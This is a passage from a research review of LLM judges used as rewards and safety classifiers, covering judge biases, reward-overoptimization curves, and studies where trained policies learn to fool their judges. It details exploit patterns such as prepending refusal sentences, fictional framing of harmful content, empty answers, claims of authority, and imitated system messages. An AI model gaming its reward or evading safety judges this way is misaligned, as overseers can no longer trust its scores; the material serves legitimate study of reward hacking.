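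Tone explains some of the judges' errors. Gao took responses that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them without changing the harmful part. A refusal sentence at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of the prompted judges' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. The two Qwen judges had only 47 and 16 correct flags to test. Two annotators checked 80 of the reversed cases. They mostly agreed that the harm remained, and after discussion they concluded that it did in all 80. The refusal sentence had also misled one of the annotators in two of the cases they first disagreed on. The classifier was vulnerable to a different attack, which used its weights and reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts.

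Apologies also affect judges that compare two responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except for an added apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the apologetic copy, a net preference of 97 percentage points. Most other judges also preferred the apologetic copy, but Command R preferred the one without an apology by 49 points. In a second test, the responses came from different models, and adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points.

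The second test is the better guide for comparing models. Responses that one policy writes to the same prompt probably fall between the two tests, since they often differ only in detail. The judges' agreement with people ranged from 62% to 71%, and judges with higher agreement were not consistently better at ignoring apologies and other irrelevant features. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that restyling the output could also change a safety judge's error rate by up to 24 percentage points.

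A judge can have high overall agreement with a reference judge and still miss every harmful answer. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight models sort responses to attacks into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. On 900 responses from Gemma-3-12B, the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128 compliant answers. Llama-3.1-8B found none of them, labelling 96 as evasions and 32 as refusals. It still agreed with the reference on 78% of all responses because most were obvious refusals. Calling every response a refusal would have given almost 72% agreement.

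The reference judge also makes mistakes. In a small sample of these responses that people labelled, it marked about half as many as compliant as the people did, so the true number of missed harms is probably higher.

Many of the missed answers presented harmful material as fiction or history. Bin Safi's instructions defined an evasion as a reply that retreats into a story, a general overview or a disclaimer without giving harmful detail. The smaller judges seem to have matched answers to this definition by their style and overlooked the harmful detail. On responses from another model, 26 of the compliant answers came from prompts with a fictional frame. Llama-3.1-8B recognised none of them, while gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before giving a verdict, recognised all 26. These are real examples of the cautious harmful answer in the earlier invented game, and a defender trained against the weaker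 judge would not be penalised for writing them. Counting how often a judge uses each label would reveal the problem without human labels.

### Length, order and family resemblance

Some judge biases can help either the attacker or the defender. The standard way to measure them is with pairs of responses that should tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) defines a judge's bias toward longer text as the share of such pairs where the judge picks the longer response minus the share where it picks the shorter one. A judge that picks the longer response in 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter one in 10 has a bias of 0.4.

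The evidence on length is mixed. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models rated how wordy a set of responses was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with actual length, compared with 0.44 for people. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that read both images and text were more sensitive to length than to response order. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons, however, lengthening responses without changing their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points. Longer responses often contain more information, so some of the bias that other studies measured may have been a preference for content.

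A judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees two answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of everyday answers, and 55.4% of the verdicts changed when the two answers were swapped. Judging each pair in both orders exposes this error but doubles the number of verdicts.

The judges also gave answers from their own model family about 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and controlling for that reduced the effect by 61%. The comparisons concerned general quality, so they don't establish that safety judges behave the same way. Safety training can also pair a model with a judge from its own family, as when Wen and colleagues trained Qwen models with Qwen3Guard.

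### Judges that are wrong together

If each judge made its own unrelated mistakes, agreement between judges would be good evidence that a verdict was right. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a concordance score. If a fraction *p* of the judges call a response harmful, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where a term with a zero fraction counts as zero. The score is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one vote scores only about 0.19.

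Agreement among the judges was a poor guide to accuracy across the 100 requests. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Their average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either.

Another test held out one judge at a time and measured its accuracy on the responses that all the others had misjudged. Three judges with overall accuracies between 51% and 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these responses. If the judges' errors were independent, the two accuracies would be about the same. A majority vote among the judges would have been wrong on these responses.

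*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* points out that the usual precautions of using several judges and reversing the order of responses reduce the variation between verdicts but don't remove a bias that all the judges share. This limits how much a panel of judges can help, especially if the judges learned from similar data.

### Empty answers accepted as correct

Judges of correctness have an easier task than safety judges because they can compare an answer with a reference solution, but they can still make serious errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave these judges ten replies that contained no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that only announces a solution. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate (FPR) across the ten replies and five sets of questions, followed by its highest FPR for any one reply on any one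 set. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Average FPR | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than the 7B version did, but it accepted empty replies about five times as often. The agreement test could hardly detect this weakness because it used a model's genuine attempts to answer the questions. A policy in training isn't limited to genuine attempts and can produce empty replies.

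Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average false positive rate (FPR) from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference solution, worked better. On school arithmetic problems, this reduced the larger model's FPR from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge may need the question to recognise a correct answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

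As a remedy, the researchers trained their own judge, Master-RM-7B. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled each fragment as incorrect, and added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The test replies were not among the fragments, so the improvement carried over to unseen empty replies.

Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness when a training run failed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and most introduced a solution and then stopped, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was marking them correct.

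## How true quality changes as the judge's score is pushed up

Quality often declines more gradually than in the failed run that Zhao and colleagues describe. Early in training, much of what raises the score also makes the responses better. Later, the policy raises its score mainly by exploiting the judge's errors, and true quality falls. This second phase is called overoptimization, and researchers need a gold label that the policy never trains on to detect it.

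### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments throughout many training runs would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

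The two optimization methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses to a prompt and the judge keeps the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but a larger *n* selects more strongly for whatever the judge rewards.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the small judge scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 responses, the small judge scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Results for a single prompt vary erratically (the small judge's top choice among 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55), but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

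The curves relate the gold score *R* to the distance *d* that the policy has moved from its starting point, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The starting policy has a score of 0. For best-of-n sampling, the fitted curve is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β depend on the judge, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α reflects how much true quality the policy gains as it moves, and β how quickly the judge's errors cancel that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

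### Where the curves peak

True quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β), with a gold score of α² / (4β).

At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β × exp(α/β − 1).

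The gain is gone at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far.

Suppose a policy trains by reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4 (invented values). Its quality peaks at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gold score of about 1.8. If training continues to d = 8, the gold score falls to about 1.3, and at d ≈ 12.2 the policy is no better than when it started. If a better judge lowers β to 0.3, the peak moves to d ≈ 10.3 and the gold score there rises to about 3.1. A modest improvement in the judge can raise the peak gold score substantially because β is inside the exponential that determines where the peak falls.

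KL divergences are not comparable between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so even 60,000 responses per prompt give only about 10. Reinforcement learning has a much larger divergence for the same change in quality. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small judge's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike.

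Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those the judge was trained on. For instance, a judge might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random noise in the judge can't explain the decline. If the judge's score were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both followed a bell curve, half of every gain in the score would be real and quality would never fall.

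### What moved the peak, and what didn't

With larger judges, true quality peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every judge size, while β shrank smoothly as the judge grew. More preference data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Policy size mattered surprisingly little. With a 12-million-parameter judge, a 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less. However, their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. The researchers tested only these two sizes and caution that a closer study might find trends they missed.

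The KL penalty acted only as a form of early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point. At any given distance from that point, the penalty raised the judge's score without changing the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Stopping early helps only if developers know when to stop, and they can't determine that from the judge's score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer medical and science questions, and a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. In every run, the judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint. Under the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the score from a reference panel of three stronger models peaked much earlier. On HealthBench, a separate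 medical benchmark, the policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that doesn't need a second judge. The policy writes answers while it can see the criteria, and the researchers then compute how much less probable those answers are when the criteria are hidden. The difference shrinks while the policy is learning to satisfy the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It requires a written list of criteria, so it would need adapting for a judge such as WildGuard, which only assigns labels.

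### The same shape without a reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a reward model, by making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarizing Reddit posts, using policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

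Quality rose and then fell here too. When the researchers let the policy move far from its starting point, it often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, but the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in *d*, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to gaps in the data. Suppose one person prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. The training objective is satisfied if A and B are equally likely. A policy can meet that condition by splitting evenly between them, or by giving both the same tiny probability and nearly always writing C. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, which leaves room for many solutions of the second kind.

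### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed, the average gain in true quality is at most

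σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality across responses and *p* is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt.

The data limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt at hand. The data contain no information about other responses. The best of 2pM draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), so no method of optimization can gain much more than that from the comparisons. The other limit, σ√(2K), is the most a policy can raise its average by moving a distance of √K.

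If *p* is 0.01 and there are 100,000 comparisons, the data support a gain of at most 3.90σ, and a KL divergence above about 7.6 can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.45σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a smaller allowance leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

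The researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with each judge. For the smallest judge, √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, and log M explained 99.0%. The evidence that the peak grows slowly is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root, although tests with the larger judges did favour the square root. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

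The formula bounds the height of the peak but doesn't describe the fall after it. The experiments also reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The formula gives no value for a prompted judge, which has no preference dataset of its own, so evidence about such judges has to come from training runs.

### Rising acceptance without any improvement

With a prompted judge, the early improvement in true quality may never appear. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and had each model grade its own answers without a reference solution. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When an exact check of the answer replaced the judge in an otherwise identical run, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate showed no such inflation.

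Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the models answer without working through the problem. This matters because the room for exploitation depends on how often the policy is wrong. If *a* is its accuracy and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (share of correct answers rejected),

which can't exceed 1 − a. With accuracy near 20%, the gap reached 74 percentage points out of a possible 80. When the models could reason and their accuracy was above 75%, it was only 9 to 13 points.

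*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used a separate, fixed judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, briefly trained on 2,000 worked solutions. The study paired them with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families in 12 combinations, each run two to four times. The judge was given the problem and the policy's solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. Its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" set the reward. Training used the group-based method with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty.

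The next table gives the averages for each pairing. AUROC measures how well the judge ranked correct answers above wrong ones before training. Acceptance and accuracy are for 200 held-out problems at the start and at step 150, with the policy always choosing its most probable next token. Onset and depth describe exploitation on the training problems and are explained below.

| Judge | Policy | AUROC | Acceptance | Accuracy | Onset (step) | Depth |
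|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 45 | 0.41 |
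| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 34 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | not logged | 61% → 47% | 18 | 0.98 |

Acceptance rose in every pairing where Wang logged it. Average accuracy was never measured at more than 4 points above its starting value, and it fell a long way under the weaker judges. By step 150, OLMo-2-1B was accepting nearly every answer from a policy that was right 2% of the time. Zhou predicts the largest possible gap between acceptance and accuracy from the policy's starting accuracy, assuming that accuracy stays about the same. That would cap the gap here at 67 points, but it reached 98 because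 accuracy collapsed.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The accepted wrong answers were generally no longer than the rejected ones, so these policies weren't simply exploiting a preference for length.

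Wang tested whether the training recipe could teach the policies anything by repeating it with the correct answers as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy's accuracy rose 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of improvement under the judges is due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy under the judges may come from the recipe or the policy's own limits. The control had only two runs per policy.

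Accuracy on the training problems could easily have given the opposite impression. It was measured on answers whose tokens were picked partly at random, and it rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, for example from 24% to 39% for the smaller policy under Qwen2.5-3B. Wang checked four of the rising pairings at step 50 and found that the policies had mostly become more consistent. They more often gave the answers that were already most probable, but did not solve noticeably more problems when they always chose the most probable token. The same thing happened early in training when the correct answers were the reward.

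### Better judges and shallower exploitation

Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers, then tracked its FPR. The depth of exploitation is

(FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR),

averaged over steps 101 to 150. For the smaller policy under Qwen2.5-3B, the FPR rose from 27% to 86%, which is about 0.8 of the possible increase. Onset is the first step at which this fraction reaches 0.3 and stays there for two consecutive measurements.

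Exploitation was shallower when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between this ability, measured by AUROC, and the depth of exploitation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Larger judges did better within each family, but size predicted depth poorly across families. With the smaller policy, depth was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion OLMo judge.

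AUROC doesn't always predict how much a judge will be exploited either. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same AUROC on the larger policy's answers, but the policy exploited Qwen3-0.6B sooner and more deeply. Average accuracy doesn't show whether a policy will ever write the outputs that a judge gets wrong. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines that question.

### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

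These results bear on a dispute about whether a judge's exploitability depends on its own quality or on how capable it is compared with the policy. If it depends on relative capability, a judge that is safe today would become unsafe as policies improve. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) formalises this idea by modelling the chance of successful oversight as a function of the two models' capabilities.

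Most experiments can't separate the two views, because replacing a judge with a better one also changes the gap. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics with a fixed, smaller judge. In the runs without an opponent, accuracy rose to about 73% and then declined. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and shortening its responses, exploitation came faster, as both views predict. The judge could solve only 67% of the problems on its own, less than the policy's peak, so a judge can evidently help a policy become better than itself before the policy learns to exploit it.

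Wang tested whether the gap between judge and policy determines how soon exploitation starts. The gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUROC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. It was larger for the Qwen2.5-3B judge and the smaller policy (2.40) than for the Qwen2.5-7B judge and the larger policy (1.49). If the gap determined the timing, exploitation of the 3B judge should have started at the same time or later. It started after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7B judge. A second comparison, chosen in advance like the first, also contradicted this prediction, with onsets at 14 and 23 steps.

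Twelve pairings still can't show whether AUROC or the gap is the better explanation. They include only two policies, and for each policy the gap is the judge's AUROC on a different scale, minus a constant. AUROC and the gap therefore rank the judges identically among the seven pairings with the smaller policy, and only the difference between the policies can distinguish the two explanations. The rank correlation with onset was 0.51 for AUROC and 0.15 for the gap, but both intervals include zero. For both onset and depth, the interval for the difference between the two correlations also includes zero, at its lower edge. Even these intervals are too narrow, because Wang's calculation treats the pairings as independent although they share judges and policies.

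The pairings also leave out the case that most worries Kenton and colleagues, a judge much weaker than the policy. In 11 of the 12, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The one smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the policy's 61%. Its results showed no sign of a gap effect, but it came from a different model generation than the policy, and the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge used for comparison already accepted nearly everything.

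Experiments that change the policy and keep the judge are a more direct test, and the few available suggest that judge quality matters more than policy size. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that their judge newly counted as met and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini judging medical answers, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and the 7-billion-parameter policy, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The 2022 comparison supports the same conclusion with a much larger size difference between judge and policy, since one policy had 100 times as many parameters as the judge and the other had 500 times as many.

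Rafailov and colleagues found more overoptimization in smaller policies. In their methods, however, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a worse judge.

A judge's quality is hard to measure before training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and rated the policies with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Making the judge larger kept helping even when it was already larger than the policy. Judges that reasoned before choosing a story agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately, but they produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a judge and policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's gold rating under the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen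 to 501 by step 460. Under the judge that answered immediately, it peaked at 961. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

### What an adaptive opponent would change

All of these results come from one policy at a time, with prompts from a fixed source and, where there was a separate judge, a judge that stayed fixed. In an attacker–defender game, the attacker writes the prompts and keeps changing them. The curves are therefore a guide to what can go wrong, but their numbers don't apply to such a game.

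The distance *d* measures only how far the policy has moved. The judge reads both the prompt and the response, so an attacker can give it unfamiliar inputs by writing new kinds of prompts, even while the defender stays close to its starting point. A KL penalty on the defender does not prevent this. An AUROC measured on the starting policy's outputs also becomes less informative, because the attacker soon replaces the prompts that produced them.

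As in the earlier invented game, the attacker's reward pushes it toward prompts where the judge raises false alarms and away from prompts where the judge misses harm. The defender should therefore learn needless refusals sooner, and learn to exploit missed harms more slowly, than it would when training on a fixed set of prompts. The experiments with a single policy can't test either prediction.

When two players train against each other and one's gain is the other's loss, developers would also lose a rough indicator of progress. With a single policy, a rising score at least shows that the policy is moving along the curve of true quality against the judge's score. With two players, the score can stay level while both change, as Kenton and colleagues note about their own training. A level score could then mean that both players are improving or that both are getting better at exploiting the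 judge.

Gao and colleagues expected their curves to have limits of this kind. They distinguish a policy that drifts into outputs the judge scores wrongly from one that actively manipulates the judge. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the judge, and they advise caution in extending the curves to models that can.

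## Which of a judge's errors training finds first

Training can lead a policy into a judge's error only if the policy already sometimes writes the kind of response that the judge wrongly rewards. A response that never appears earns no reward, so training can't reinforce it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a toy policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Features that tended to accompany rewarded actions became more common, even though the reward ignored them, but a feature that no action displayed could not change.

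### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, by Lyu, Zhao and Qin, combines the two conditions into one number. It concerns patterns of worthless answer, such as a lone "{" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each pattern,

exposure = propensity × FPR,

where propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that fit the pattern, and FPR is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Multiplying by the number of answers per training step gives the number of rewards the pattern can expect to earn in each step.

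Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.61). A pattern that appears in only 0.5% of them but fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. Training should find the more common pattern first, although the rarer one would look more dangerous in an audit of the judge alone.

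Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested this by training a single policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems. A judge compared each answer with a reference solution, and its verdict was the only reward. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fitted any of the study's 14 patterns of worthless answer, which was too few for training to reinforce, so the researchers planted the patterns. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless ones so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the starting policy to keep a pattern's frequency independent of how well it fooled the judges.

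The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test answers that fit the pattern and were wrong but accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of FPR and propensity. It had the highest FPR in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

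FPR alone predicted whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all nearly as well as exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.974. The experiment probably overstates how well FPR predicts exploitation, because the planted doses differed by a factor of only 13, and the natural frequencies of different errors may differ far more.

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.379. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B correctly judged 93.3% of the policy's ordinary answers, and a version fine-tuned for checking answers correctly judged 97.9%. But the fine-tuned version accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

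### Predictions made before training

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, a pattern took hold after being rewarded between 234 and 804 times, so doubling its exposure about halved the time it took. No pattern expected to yield fewer than 1.92 rewards per step took hold within the 300 steps.

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. In six of these, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. One pattern in each pair was more common, and the other fooled the judge more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. In one run, the policy claimed special authority for its answer 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted 61% of those claims. It gave an empty explanation of why the answer was correct 0.6% of the time, and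 the judge accepted 90% of those explanations. The researchers predicted that the claims of authority would take hold around step 82, with a range of 44 to 153, and they took hold at step 60. In all six runs, the onset fell within the predicted range but came earlier than the central estimate.

For the other four runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might to patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would come to exploit in three of the four runs, and FPR alone did so in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern exploited originally, the policy found another, and exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later than before. A patch therefore delays exploitation only briefly when the judge has other flaws with similar exposure.

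Exposure doesn't account for how often the judge accepts the policy's outputs in general. Its one wrong prediction was for a pattern that imitates a system message. The judge accepted this pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's outputs overall. Group-based training reinforces responses that score above their group's average, and this pattern's acceptance rate was only slightly above average.

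The group's average acceptance also changes during training, so exposure can't predict which pattern will dominate in the end. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the pattern with the higher FPR took hold second, 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first, and had displaced it by the end of training. For instance, once claims of authority fill most of a group, the group's average acceptance approaches 61%, so an empty explanation that the judge accepts 90% of the time scores well above average. This requires the policy to still be writing empty explanations. In one run it had stopped writing them by then, and claims of authority remained dominant.

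Because the patterns were planted, these results show that raising a pattern's frequency makes training find it sooner, but not which patterns a policy would find by itself. They are also limited to one small policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a case without planting. Ten training runs against the same judge differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. When a pattern starts out rare, chance evidently plays a large part in whether training finds it.

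Exposure also helps explain why Wang's policies could exploit their judges without planted patterns. Most of the errors those judges accepted were ordinary mistakes, which weak policies make often. If 70% of answers are wrong and the judge accepts a quarter of those, 256 answers contain about 45 rewarded errors. The errors vary, so the reward is spread over many patterns, but training can start reinforcing them from the first step.

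### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

Every case of exploitation in the main runs occurred on problems that were hard for the policy. The researchers classed a problem as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. They compared twelve pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run with hard problems. In the other five, it did not exploit the judge in either run.

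The group-based method accounts for much of this. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

(The 7 and 8 come from a slightly different version of the standard deviation than the earlier examples used, so the only rewarded response in a group of eight gets about 2.5 instead of 2.6.) Each accepted response counts more when acceptance is rarer. The next table applies this to the two sets of problems and to a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time. Its last row comes from the same formula, with the acceptance rate taken as 21% on the hard problems and 64% on the easy ones.

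| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy's accuracy | 16.6% | 76.1% |
| Responses accepted early in training | 19–23% | 61–67% |
| Advantage of an accepted response | 1.7–2.0 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Average advantage of the pattern | about +0.9 | about −0.06 |

The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of worthless answers on both sets. But most of the policy's honest attempts fail on hard problems, so the pattern passes more often than they do and training favours it. On easy problems, honest attempts pass about as often as the pattern, so training does not favour it. The two sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

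In an attacker–defender game, the attacker influences how hard the prompts are. These runs all trained one policy on a fixed set of problems, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. The attacker is rewarded when the judge rejects the defender's responses. As it finds more prompts that lead to rejections, the defender's groups contain fewer accepted responses, and each accepted response gets a larger advantage, whether it is safe or the judge missed the harm. A stronger attacker may therefore make the defender learn to exploit the judge faster.

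Two things would weaken this effect. First, a defender can usually refuse. If the judge reliably accepts refusals, the group's average reward stays high, so a disguised harmful answer gains little. The effect should be strongest where the attack has suppressed refusals or where refusing earns no reward. Second, the attacker will tend to abandon the prompts on which the judge misses harm, as in the earlier invented game.

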